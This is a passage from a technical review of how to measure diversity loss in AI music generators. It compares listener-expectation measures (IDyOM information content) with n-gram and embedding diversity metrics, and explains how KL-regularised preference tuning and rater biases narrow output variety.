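The results for chords and for melodies could both be right. Cheung and colleagues measured uncertainty just before one chord, where a surprise can stand out against a firm prediction. Over a whole melody, entropy is the average IC that the model's own predictions imply, so a listener may get used to a certain level of surprise and prefer music that stays near it. This explanation does not reconcile the two studies of melodies. The 2025 study has the stronger evidence of the two, since it found the interaction in two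 large samples, and models that included it also predicted people's favourite genres and their pleasure in real compositions. *From prediction to pleasure* (Divarco, 2026) used a similar choice task with 100 people in an fMRI scanner. Preferences again followed an inverted U that shifted with entropy, and activity in the right anterior superior temporal gyrus, an auditory region, reflected both effects.

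Three other experiments, by Korkor and colleagues, did not find the curve. In all three, liking fell as the altered note became less probable, and in the first, IC explained 61% of the variance in average liking. The fall was similar for new melodies, so prior exposure did not account for it. A single odd note in a melody of a few seconds may sound like a mistake, whereas a composer can prepare a surprise and build on it. Participants also rated surprise and liking on the same page, so one rating may have influenced the other.

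Albury and colleagues found an inverted U between liking and listeners' own ratings of predictability, but no significant relationship, straight or curved, between liking and mean IC. They suggest that averaging IC over all the notes may misrepresent how predictable a melody is. In *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning*, an inverted U and a straight line fitted the ratings about equally well, perhaps because the melodies covered a narrow range of IC.

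Repetition is the closest these experiments come to using a homogenised generator, and its effect on liking varies. Over seven hearings, Gold and colleagues' listeners liked the excerpts less and less, although their preference for intermediate IC persisted. When Korkor and colleagues played a jazz phrase three times in a row, surprise fell with each repetition but liking did not change. In *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward*, 1,185 adults across nine studies heard melodies in an invented scale and learned to like the ones they heard more often. Familiarity can thus raise or lower liking, though exact repetition is an extreme form of similarity.

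### Whose expectations the model represents

An average curve may fit only a few of the individual listeners. When Gold and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each of their 43 listeners, it bent downwards for 31. IC explained an average of 12% of the variance in each person's liking, with a range of 0.5% to 42%. Listeners with greater musical sophistication had narrower preferences and tended to prefer lower IC, but years of playing an instrument made no difference in the second experiment.

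Korkor and colleagues looked for links with creativity, openness to experience and musical background, and found almost none that held up across experiments. Omigie and Ricci, however, found that two groups of curious people differed in how their enjoyment changed with IC. Known traits still explain little of why one person enjoys a surprise that another dislikes. A homogenised generator might suit the average rater but disappoint many users.

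The studies also share a narrow musical background. Gold, Korkor, Albury and their colleagues all trained IDyOM on the same 903 melodies (152 Canadian folk songs, 566 German folk songs and 185 Bach chorales), so agreement between their results partly reflects their use of the same trained model. Gold and colleagues also turned away three volunteers who named jazz or atonal music among their favourites, because the corpus would not represent those volunteers' expectations. Korkor and colleagues recruited participants in the United Kingdom, and Albury and colleagues in the United States and Canada.

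*Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (2025) reports the same bias in research on taste more broadly. Its own data come from 4,835 people in ten countries. IDyOM can learn from any repertoire, but a researcher who trains it on Indian ragas, for example, would need to check its predictions against the responses of listeners who know ragas.

The studies are also limited by the length of their melodies, which lasted about four to nine seconds in those by Korkor and Albury and their colleagues, and about 30 seconds in Gold's. A generated song may run for three minutes, with chords, drums and a voice. Ratings of a short flute melody can't show how a listener forgets the opening, gets bored or waits for the chorus to return over that time.

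### Chart melodies since 1950

Researchers can test methods for comparing collections on human music first, because popular songs have changed over time and the dates are known. Hamilton and Pearce transcribed the main melodies, nearly always the vocal line, of the five biggest songs of each year in the US *Billboard* charts. Most songs have separate melodies for sections such as the verse and the chorus, so the dataset contains 1,131 melodies, which average about 49 notes and 23 seconds.

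The team described each melody by eight features. Only two measure IC, one for pitch and one for rhythm. The other six need no expectation model:

- tonal strength, or how closely the melody keeps to one major or minor key
- the spread of its pitches
- the average interval between successive notes
- notes per second
- notes per bar
- the proportion of successive time gaps that are equal.

Hamilton and Pearce averaged each feature by year and looked for abrupt shifts in two ways. They first ran four detection algorithms on each feature separately and accepted a date if at least two features changed together. They then ran four other algorithms on all eight features at once. Both methods found shifts within a year of 1975 and 2000, and the IC of pitch and rhythm fell at both dates. Only the feature-by-feature method found a shift in 1996.

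| | 1950–1974 | 1975–1999 | 2000–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC of pitch and rhythm | Highest | Lower | Lowest |
| Average interval (semitones) | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Range containing two-thirds of the pitches (semitones) | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Notes per second | 1.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Notes per bar | 4.2 | 5 | 6.3 |

The article ranks the eras by IC without giving averages in bits, so the other features give a better idea of the size of the change. From the first era to the last, the average interval shrank by 13% and the range by about a fifth, while notes per second rose by 56%. The faster notes complicate the claim that melodies became simpler. If the IC features are averages per note, IC would have had to fall by more than 36% for listeners to receive less information per second. Hamilton and Pearce found that, after 2000, years with denser melodies tended to have lower IC.

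They suggest that the two trends may be connected. Temperley has argued that when one aspect of music becomes more complex, others must become more stable if listeners are to follow it. A fast vocal line may need small intervals and plenty of repetition. Complexity may also have moved from melody into timbre, since anyone with a laptop can now create almost any sound. They also suggest that software built around loops may have encouraged songwriters to repeat phrases. They offer all of this as speculation and add that lower complexity does not make the music worse.

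The decline in IC does not show that chart melodies became more alike, because mean IC combines variety with closeness to convention. Five songs could each repeat a simple riff of their own and have low IC without sharing a single phrase. A 49-note melody averaging 2 bits per note has a probability of 2⁻⁹⁸, and a model can assign that probability to as many as 2⁹⁸ different melodies. Even at 1 bit per note, the limit would be 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion. The yearly averages also discard the differences between songs, which a measure of homogenisation needs.

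In *The evolution of popular music*, Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015) measured variety between songs. They analysed 30-second clips of 17,094 recordings, 86% of the songs in the *Billboard* Hot 100 from 1960 to 2010, and described each by its chord changes and timbres. The two measures that changed most were the effective number of harmonic and timbral types in use each year and the spread of songs around the year's average. Both fell to a low around 1986, mainly because loud guitars and aggressive drums came to dominate, then rose to a peak in the early 2000s as rap and related genres spread. Mauch and colleagues found no evidence that the charts had become progressively more uniform.

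Between 1986 and the early 2000s, hit songs became more varied in harmony and timbre, while the melodies of the biggest hits became simpler. The two studies cover different aspects of music and different samples, and Hamilton and Pearce warn that five songs a year cannot represent popular music in general. Neither study measured whether the melodies grew more alike. Researchers could find out by calculating the IC of each melody given the others from its era. Those other melodies would have to come from different songs, since a verse and a chorus from the same song may share material.

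## Setting expectation measures beside existing diversity metrics

Researchers already measure diversity in several ways without modelling a listener. Most of these metrics are easier to compute than an output's IC given the other outputs, so an expectation model is worth the effort only if it detects something they don't.

Suppose a generator produces four short tunes from one prompt. Three are the opening of "Frère Jacques" in C major (C–D–E–C), and the fourth is the same opening in G major (G–A–B–G). The table compares each metric's value for this set with its value for a set of four identical copies in C.

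| Metric | Three in C, one in G | All four in C | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct notes (distinct-1) | 0.38 | 0.19 | More variety |
| Expectation-adjusted distinct notes (EAD) | 0.67 | 0.33 | More variety |
| Self-BLEU | 0.75 | 1 | Less variety |
| Compression ratio | 1.6 | 2.3 | Less variety |
| Mean pairwise embedding distance | 0.5 | 0 | More variety |
| Vendi Score | 1.75 | 1 | More variety |
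| Effective rank | 1.93 | 1 | More variety |
| Fréchet distance to a reference set | 0.13 | 1 | Greater difference from the reference |

### Counting repeated fragments

An n-gram is a run of n successive symbols, such as notes or words. The metric distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. The four tunes contain 16 notes in total and six different notes, so distinct-1 is 6/16, or 0.375. They contain 12 pairs of successive notes and six different pairs, so distinct-2 is 6/12, or 0.5.

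Distinct-n falls as outputs get longer, because a long text has more chances to reuse a word. The expectation-adjusted version, EAD, corrects for this by dividing U by the number of different n-grams that random draws would produce:

EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ]),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. (The "expectation" here is a statistical average and has nothing to do with listeners.) With 12 pitch names, 16 random draws would produce about nine different notes, so EAD is 6/9. If the generator played each tune twice, distinct-1 would halve to 0.19, but EAD would fall only to 0.53.

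Neither version distinguishes repetition within a piece from repetition across pieces. Four pieces that each repeat a different note (C–C–C–C, E–E–E–E, G–G–G–G and B–B–B–B) have a distinct-1 of 4/16, and so do four copies of C–D–E–F.

Self-BLEU does separate these cases. BLEU is a score for machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N),

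where pₙ is the proportion of the text's n-grams that match and b is a penalty for being too short. To calculate self-BLEU, researchers score each output with the other outputs as its references, then average the results. In the example, each tune in C scores 1 and the tune in G scores 0, which gives 0.75. The four single-note pieces would score 0, and the four copies of C–D–E–F would score 1. But self-BLEU detects only exact matches, so it treats the tune in G as completely new.

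The compression ratio is the size of all the outputs together divided by their size after compression. If a simple compressor replaces each exact repeat of a tune with one symbol, the 16 notes shrink to 10 symbols, a ratio of 1.6. Of the existing metrics, this is the closest to an expectation measure, because a compressor saves space by predicting what comes next. PPM, the method IDyOM uses, began as a compression algorithm. Unlike an expectation measure, the ratio also rises when a piece repeats itself, so it mixes repetition within pieces with repetition across them, as distinct-n does.

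These metrics need no embedding model or reference corpus, and they work with a handful of outputs. Comparing generators requires the same number of outputs from each, because a larger set contains more repeats.

### Comparing embeddings

Pieces can be alike without sharing any exact fragment. To detect this, researchers turn each output into an embedding and average the distances between pairs:

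D = 1 − the mean of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs,

where eᵢ is the embedding of output i and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that an embedding model treats the two keys as unrelated. Three of the six pairs then have a distance of 1 and three have a distance of 0, so D is 0.5. An embedding model that ignored key would give 0, because it would represent all four tunes identically. The result depends heavily on the embedding model, and researchers should compare generators only under the same one.

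The mean distance also says little about how the outputs are arranged. Sixteen pieces might form two tight clusters of eight, or every piece might be moderately similar to every other. The mean distance could be about 0.5 either way. The Vendi Score distinguishes the two by estimating the effective number of different outputs:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of outputs. They add up to 1 and behave like the proportions of separate kinds of output. For the four tunes they are 3/4 and 1/4, and the score is 1.75. The two clusters of eight would score 2, and the 16 moderately similar pieces about 7.

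Effective rank applies the same formula to the singular values of the embeddings, after dividing them by their sum. The singular values are the square roots of the unscaled eigenvalues. Taking square roots gives rare kinds of output more weight, which raises the result for the four tunes to 1.93. Neither measure can exceed the number of outputs, so 16 samples can score at most 16, even if the model can produce 50 kinds of music.

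The Fréchet distance compares the generated set with a reference set. It summarises each set's embeddings by their mean μ and covariance Σ, a table of how the coordinates vary together, and calculates

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the reference set has two tunes in each key, the distance is 0.13 for the mixed set, of which 0.125 comes from the shift in the mean. For four copies in C it is 1, half from the shift and half from the lost spread. The single figure does not show which part changed. It also rises if a generator is more varied than the reference, and it would be almost zero for a generator that copied the reference songs. It needs an embedding model, a reference set and enough samples to estimate the covariance, often thousands.

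*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* cites a benchmark in which listeners made over 15,000 comparisons of music from 12 generators. Fréchet Audio Distance tracked their preferences only when computed with some embedding models.

### Four metrics on one language model

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of such metrics across the stages of training. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about values. For each prompt, usually 500 per task, they drew 16 answers with the same sampling settings for every version. They measured EAD, embedding distance, the Vendi Score and logical diversity, which uses a classifier to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A logical diversity score of 0 means the answers all imply each other, 1 means they are neutral, and anything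 higher means they tend to conflict.

The losses quoted earlier for two versions of Olmo 3 were decreases in embedding distance. The table adds the final training stage, reinforcement learning (RL), and a third version trained with RL directly from the base model. It gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
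|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it learned to do so by imitating just two other models. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this narrow source explains its large initial loss of diversity, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and was then trained on examples from more sources. This restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, leaving more for DPO to remove. The effect of DPO on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a model with a different training history.

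The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised the diversity of Instruct by 21% of the base level, and RL then removed 37%. Switching off the written reasoning in Think did not restore its diversity, so the loss was not a side effect of that format.

Some of the lost diversity had come from wrong answers. To estimate how much, the team repeated the measurement using only correct answers on six tasks where correctness can be checked. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the embedding distance between all answers fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in Instruct, while the distance between correct answers fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. About a tenth of the total fall was therefore narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from removing faulty programs. The team attributes 83% of the loss to such narrowing on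 a test of following precise formatting instructions, and 57–64% on mathematics.

Music has no correct answers, so the same split is impossible. Researchers could approximate it by having listeners flag outputs with obvious faults, such as glitches or broken endings, and measuring diversity with and without those outputs.

### When the metrics disagree

In creative writing, two of the four metrics moved sharply in opposite directions.

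| Version | EAD | Embedding distance | Vendi Score | Logical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 1.16 |
| Think after supervised fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.240 | 2.9 | 1.13 |
| Think after DPO | 0.83 | 0.205 | 2.6 | 1.18 |
| Think, final | 0.80 | 0.199 | 2.6 | 1.12 |
| Instruct, final | 0.79 | 0.202 | 2.6 | 1.02 |

The final Think model's stories were more than three times as varied as the base model's when measured by EAD, but 63% less varied when measured by embeddings. The Vendi Score also fell, though Karouzos and colleagues calculated it from the same embeddings, so it is not independent confirmation. Logical diversity hardly changed in Think.

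Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, but the two metrics continued to disagree during DPO. In Think, DPO raised EAD by 0.10 and lowered embedding distance by about 15%. A researcher who used only one metric could have reported that preference tuning increased or reduced diversity, depending on the metric.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied vocabulary to express much the same content. Sixteen stories might have different names, places and adjectives but all be about a lonely keeper who finds a mysterious letter.

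Repetition within stories may also contribute. EAD pools the words of all 16 stories, so a base model that gets stuck repeating a sentence scores low even if each story repeats a different one. At a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model less likely to get stuck, the base model's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.36, while embedding distance rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. This fits the explanation but does not test it. The explanation also fits the quality of the stories, since a language model acting as judge preferred the final versions' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

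The same disagreement could arise with music. A tuned generator might stop looping short phrases and write melodies with more varied notes, yet give every piece the same mood, form and instruments. Distinct-n would rise and embedding distance would fall. Expectation models could help explain this result because they can measure repetition within a piece separately from repetition across pieces.

### Text-to-music models and human recordings

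In *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) write that a generator's outputs should be as diverse as its training data in every relevant respect, such as rhythm, harmony and instrumentation. A single number cannot show whether they are, because the outputs may vary widely in one respect and little in another.

Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026), in *MADLIBS*, found such a mixture. They tested MusicGen and two diffusion models, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm. They gave each model 10,000 prompts of each of five kinds, ranging from an empty prompt to random words inserted into the grammar of real captions. All the outputs were instrumental. For comparison, they used 10,000 recordings from Jamendo, a collection of freely licensed music, and a smaller captioned subset called the Song Describer Dataset.

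| Feature | Generated music compared with human recordings |
|---|---|
| Variation in loudness | Narrower range for all three models |
| Number of instruments | Narrower range, with very sparse pieces over 2.5 times as common |
| Key | More concentrated on common keys such as C and G major |
| Balance between pitches | Similar for DiffRhythm, narrower for ACE-Step and MusicGen |
| Tempo | As wide, or wider |
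| Pieces that contain a silence | 9.1% for ACE-Step, 8.4% for DiffRhythm and 0.3% for MusicGen, against 7.2% |

The choice of model affected these features far more than the prompts did. With empty prompts excluded, the typical difference between two kinds of prompt was about a quarter of the difference between two models. One kind of prompt had only 64 possible wordings but produced about as many pieces in G major as the much more varied kinds. A user who tries one prompt at a time would have trouble noticing this sameness across prompts.

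The team also measured the mean pairwise distance between embeddings from CLAP, a network that represents sounds and captions in the same space. The mean distance was 0.61 for the human recordings, 0.52 for DiffRhythm, 0.42 for MusicGen and 0.33 for ACE-Step. ACE-Step, the newest of the three models, also followed its prompts most closely as measured by CLAP, so ranking the models on prompt-following alone would have put the least varied one first.

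The human baseline probably exaggerates the gap. The recordings came from many artists and some included singing, while the random prompts may have covered a smaller range of music. Keating and colleagues acknowledge that no definitive sample of all human music exists. They also did not compare each model before and after preference tuning, so they found narrow output but could not tell which stage of training caused it.

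None of these features depends on the order of the notes. Two generators could match on key, tempo, loudness and instruments even if one wrote a new melody each time and the other always reused the same one. CLAP might detect the reuse, but a distance of 0.33 would not show which bars the pieces have in common. IC given the other outputs could help locate those bars if researchers can transcribe the melodies accurately.

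### Convergence across language models

The longest record of sameness between different models comes from text. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 language models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind* and suggested unusual uses for ten everyday objects, a standard test of creativity.

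The team grouped the models into nine successive periods and measured the embedding distance between answers to the same prompt from different providers' models. For the unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. For the open-ended queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To keep companies with many models from dominating, the team repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The distance trended downward every time on both sets of prompts.

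The larger fall occurred on the task that explicitly asks for originality. But the team embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, so some of the fall might reflect lists becoming more similar in layout or length. Patel and colleagues also collected only one answer per model and prompt, so they could not tell whether the models' typical answers had moved closer together or each model had become less varied around the same typical answer. Training data and methods also changed in many ways over the same period, and the study does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

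No comparable record exists for music generators. Old systems often become unavailable, so researchers who wanted to build such a record would have to save each system's outputs before that happens.

### Too little variety or too much

All these comparisons depend on how much variety is appropriate. If a user asks for a twelve-bar blues, most of the outputs should share a chord pattern. A generator that returned a different pattern each time would be diverse but would not be doing what the user asked.

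*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety against a human target by means of the collision probability, C, which is the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt are identical. For long outputs, which almost never match exactly, C is their average similarity. The collision ratio is

R = C(model) / C(humans).

R is above 1 when the model is less varied than people and below 1 when it is more varied. If a generator writes "Frère Jacques" in the key of C three-quarters of the time and in the key of G otherwise, its C value is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If people split evenly between the two keys, their C value is 0.5, so R is 0.625 / 0.5 = 1.25.

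The study tested four language models trained to follow instructions, two from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family. On opinion surveys, three of them gave less varied answers than human respondents, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92, and the fourth had a ratio close to 1. On programming problems, both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and both Qwen models were more varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four models.

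The team then trained the models further on human answers. With enough data, the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. On the surveys they came within 10% of 1 after about 3,000 examples, although small amounts of data first raised the fourth model's ratio to 2.22 on one survey. A theorem in the study explains why the ratios should approach 1. The gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, measured with natural logarithms, so a divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. This guarantee covers training by imitation but not preference tuning, which aims at higher scores instead of a match with the human distribution.

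R can equal 1 even if a model and people vary in completely different ways. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, avoid this problem by measuring coverage. They embedded a set of human answers and counted how many had a model's answer close by, and how many of the model's answers fell close to a human one. As a baseline, they repeated the calculation with a second, equally large human sample in place of the model's answers.

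For Harry Potter fan fiction, 97% of passages from five language models fell within the human range, but they covered only 47% of the human passages, compared with 89% for a second human sample. The models' coverage was worst for unusual human passages, such as fragmentary prose and stories with characters from outside the series. At a higher sampling temperature, coverage increased, but more answers fell outside the human range.

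A musical version would need many human pieces written for the same prompt. Existing recordings with captions are a weaker substitute, because each caption usually has only one recording, which isn't enough to measure how much different people's pieces for that caption would vary.

### Novelty and surprise

*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* offers a way to relate embedding distances to IC. It follows the philosopher Margaret Boden, who held that a creative idea is valuable, novel and surprising. The article measures surprise by IC and novelty by the embedding distance between a generated piece and a reference set, using either the average distance to the pieces in the set or the distance to the nearest one.

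In principle, a piece can have high novelty and low IC, or the reverse. A drone for an unfamiliar instrument may be far from everything in the reference set but easy to predict after a few seconds. A piano ballad may be close to the reference set yet avoid the expected chord at every cadence. If tuning a model removed the surprises from such ballads, IC could fall while novelty stayed the same.

Listeners may not distinguish novelty from surprise. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* describes a study by Salamanca and colleagues in which 43 people with varied musical training judged unfinished pieces made with an AI assistant. Their ratings of novelty and surprise were statistically indistinguishable, and value and novelty together were enough to predict how creative they found a piece. The article argues that people find it hard to separate novelty from surprise when they give one overall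 rating to an unfinished piece, and that calculations on finished pieces could still separate them. It does not test this and calls the matter an open question.

The experiments on single altered notes give some support to the reply, since listeners' surprise followed the IC of the altered note while the rest of the melody stayed the same. For whole pieces, researchers could calculate IC and embedding distance for each output and check how strongly the two measures correlate. If both rank the outputs almost identically, an expectation model trained on a corpus adds little to the embeddings.

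Like mean IC, average novelty does not measure homogenisation, since a generator that always returned the same bizarre tune would score high every time.

### What an expectation model adds

An expectation model can detect copies only if it learns from the generator's other outputs. Suppose we apply a simple version of IDyOM to the four tunes. It predicts each note from the one before, uses escape method C, and gives all 12 pitch names an equal chance where it has no data. When one of the tunes in C is left out of training, its last three notes have an IC of 0.53 bits each, because the other two copies contain the same steps. When the tune in G is left out, its last three notes have an IC of 3.58 bits each. The overall average is 1.29 bits, and the separate values also show which tunes are alike and at which notes. If the model learned from intervals instead of pitches, the tune in G would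 be as predictable as the others.

The table compares these measures with the existing metrics.

| Measure | Responds to the order of notes | Detects sameness between pieces | Shows where it occurs | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n, EAD | Only within n notes | Yes, mixed with repetition inside pieces | Only by listing shared fragments | A few outputs |
| Self-BLEU | Only within n notes | Yes, for exact matches | Only by listing shared fragments | A few outputs |
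| Compression ratio | Yes | Yes, mixed with repetition inside pieces | Not usually | Several outputs |
| Mean embedding distance | Depends on the embedding | Yes | No | An embedding model |
| Vendi Score, effective rank | Depends on the embedding | Yes | No | An embedding model and more outputs than kinds of music |
| Fréchet distance | Depends on the embedding | Only as a smaller spread than the reference | No | An embedding model, a reference set and many outputs |
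| IC under a corpus-trained model | Yes | No | Shows surprise at each note, but not sameness | A reference corpus |
| IC given the other outputs | Yes | Yes, for features the model encodes | Yes, at each note | Enough outputs to train on |

The main advantage of an expectation model is that it gives a value, the IC, for each note. Suppose that embedding distance falls by a fifth after preference tuning. The cause could be a shared drum sound, a slower tempo or a favourite chord progression. Embedding distance alone can't distinguish between these causes, but the IC values could help narrow them down.

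The other advantage is the link with listeners, although listening experiments support IC given the other outputs only indirectly.

Embeddings can reflect timbre, production and mood, which IDyOM ignores. Audio expectation models also cover sound but are harder to train on a generator's outputs, so the choice between embeddings and expectation models is less clear for recordings than for scores.

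## How preference tuning should change information content

Researchers can read a change in IC as evidence of optimisation pressure only if they know what change that pressure should produce. For tuning with a KL penalty, the expected change is known exactly in the ideal case, where training finds the best possible model. Real training only approaches that ideal, and researchers disagree about which part of the process reduces variety most. Their explanations imply different patterns in IC.

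### The best possible tuned model

The model that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL penalty gives each piece x the probability

T(x) = B(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where B(x) is the base model's probability, r(x) is the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two outputs by dividing one probability by the other, which removes Z:

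T(x₁)/T(x₂) = B(x₁)/B(x₂) × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β).

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write either of two tunes, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With β = 0.04, the tuned model is e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely to write the higher-scoring tune, a split of about 92 to 8. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same gap makes that tune more than 10⁴³ times as likely. As β approaches zero, the value used in SMART's stress test, all the probability goes to the outputs with the highest reward.

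*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same formula, that the KL penalty rules out complete collapse. An exponential is never zero, so the optimal tuned model can still produce everything the base model can. The proof is sound but offers little practical protection, because a melody with a probability of 1 in 10⁴³ will never turn up in a sample.

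By the earlier split of mean IC, the KL penalty equals the mean IC of the tuned outputs under the base model minus the tuned model's entropy. The penalty therefore falls as the tuned model's outputs become more varied, but rises, with equal weight, as they become less likely under the base model. If every piece had the same reward, the best tuned model would be the base model.

Tuning can even increase variety. Suppose the base model writes a common tune 80% of the time and a rare one 20% of the time, and the rare one scores 0.1 higher.

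| β | Share of the rare tune | Entropy (bits) | Mean IC under the base model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 20% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.072 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.04 | 75% | 0.81 | 1.83 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 0.18 | 2.27 |

As β gets smaller, entropy rises and then falls, while IC under the base model rises throughout. Comparing one tuned model with its base could therefore show a gain in variety, a loss or no change. Tuning several models with different values of β would show the whole curve.

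All these figures are in bits per piece, but IC is usually measured in bits per note. If tuning narrows a generator's output from 1,000 equally likely pieces to 125, entropy falls by 3 bits. In pieces of 100 notes, that is only 0.03 bits per note, even though the generator no longer produces seven-eighths of the pieces. Researchers would be more likely to notice such a loss if they reported total bits per piece, or looked at the notes where the pieces diverge.

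Tuning software often departs from the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined how programs apply the KL penalty to language models. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible output, so the programs estimate the penalty from samples. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, uses the estimate in a way that changes the network somewhat differently than the true penalty would. Another way of applying the penalty has no effect on average, whatever the value of β. Two developers who report the same β may therefore have restrained their models by different amounts. The scale of the rewards also matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

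### Raters who prefer the familiar

The formula takes the reward as given, but the reward may itself favour predictable outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

r(x) = u(x) + a × log B(x),

where u(x) is the output's real usefulness and a is the strength of the bias. The best tuned model then satisfies

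T(x) ∝ B(x)^(1 + a/β) × exp(u(x)/β).

When several outputs are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them. Tuning then raises their base probabilities to a power above 1, which makes common outputs even more likely relative to rare ones.

Suppose four equally good tunes have base probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a equals β, so that the power is 2. Squaring and rescaling these gives tuned probabilities of about 73%, 18%, 4.5% and 4.5%. Entropy falls from 1.75 to 1.19 bits, but mean IC under the base model falls only to 1.36 bits, because the base model no longer matches the outputs and this adds a KL term of 0.18 bits. A researcher who used IC under the base model to measure variety would therefore miss nearly a third of the fall in entropy.

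The power applies to the probability of a whole piece, so its effect differs from that of sampling each note at a lower temperature. Suppose a base model begins 60% of its pieces with opening P, which has four equally likely continuations, and 40% with opening Q, which has only one. Each piece that starts with P has a probability of 15%, and the piece that starts with Q has a probability of 40%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them raises Q's share from 40% to 64%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the two openings alone, as a lower temperature would do at that step, reduces Q's share from 40% to 31%. Typicality bias should therefore favour openings that lead into predictable music, even if the base model used other openings more often.

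The main evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated language model responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* analyses 6,874 pairs of responses that share a prompt and a correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the response that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of *a* was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another (each ± 0.07).

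The association is strong, but it may partly reflect clarity, since equally correct responses can differ in clarity and clear writing may also be more probable. The estimates also cannot be used directly in the formula, because the analysis used log-probabilities per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. If raters respond to the average per token, the bias for a 100-token output is only a hundredth as strong as estimated. With a = 0.57 and β = 0.04, the power would then be about 1.14 instead of 15, and the entropy of the four tunes would fall only to 1.68 bits.

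Automatic judges, which developers often use in place of human raters, do not all share the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from base model to supervised fine-tuning to DPO. At each stage, the models judged 200 pairs of short stories by the other family. When asked which story was better, the OLMo-2 base model favoured the more predictable one by two or three percentage points on an average pair, after allowing for length. Zephyr's judges showed no clear preference, and neither family shifted detectably towards predictable stories during training. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it could not rule out a small shift.

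The evidence for typicality bias in music is only suggestive. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) reports that its reward model tends to score classical, jazz and pop higher for musicality than electronic or experimental music. A generator tuned on those scores might drift towards the favoured genres when a prompt leaves the genre open. However, the comparison did not measure how probable the pieces were under a base model, so it does not establish this bias. For the lower-scoring genres, the reward model was also close to average in accuracy at predicting which of two clips people preferred.

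### Majorities, single peaks and feedback

Variety can also shrink when raters have no preference for the familiar. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the loss to the way the KL-penalised objective handles disagreement. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first of two outputs, and the base model is equally likely to produce either. The usual reward model turns this split into a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)), so the best tuned model produces the outputs in the ratio

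T(x₁)/T(x₂) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

At β = 1, the tuned model reproduces the split among the raters. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the majority's choice gets a probability of 99.9999% if raters split 80–20, and 98% if they split 60–40. At β = 0.01, even a 51–49 split becomes about 98–2. Narrow preferences are probably common in music, since the MusicRL team agreed with users on only 60% of the clips they judged.

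The amplification can be useful if raters disagree because some chose carelessly, but if their tastes differ, it removes music that a large minority prefers. The reward model cannot distinguish the two cases from the split alone.

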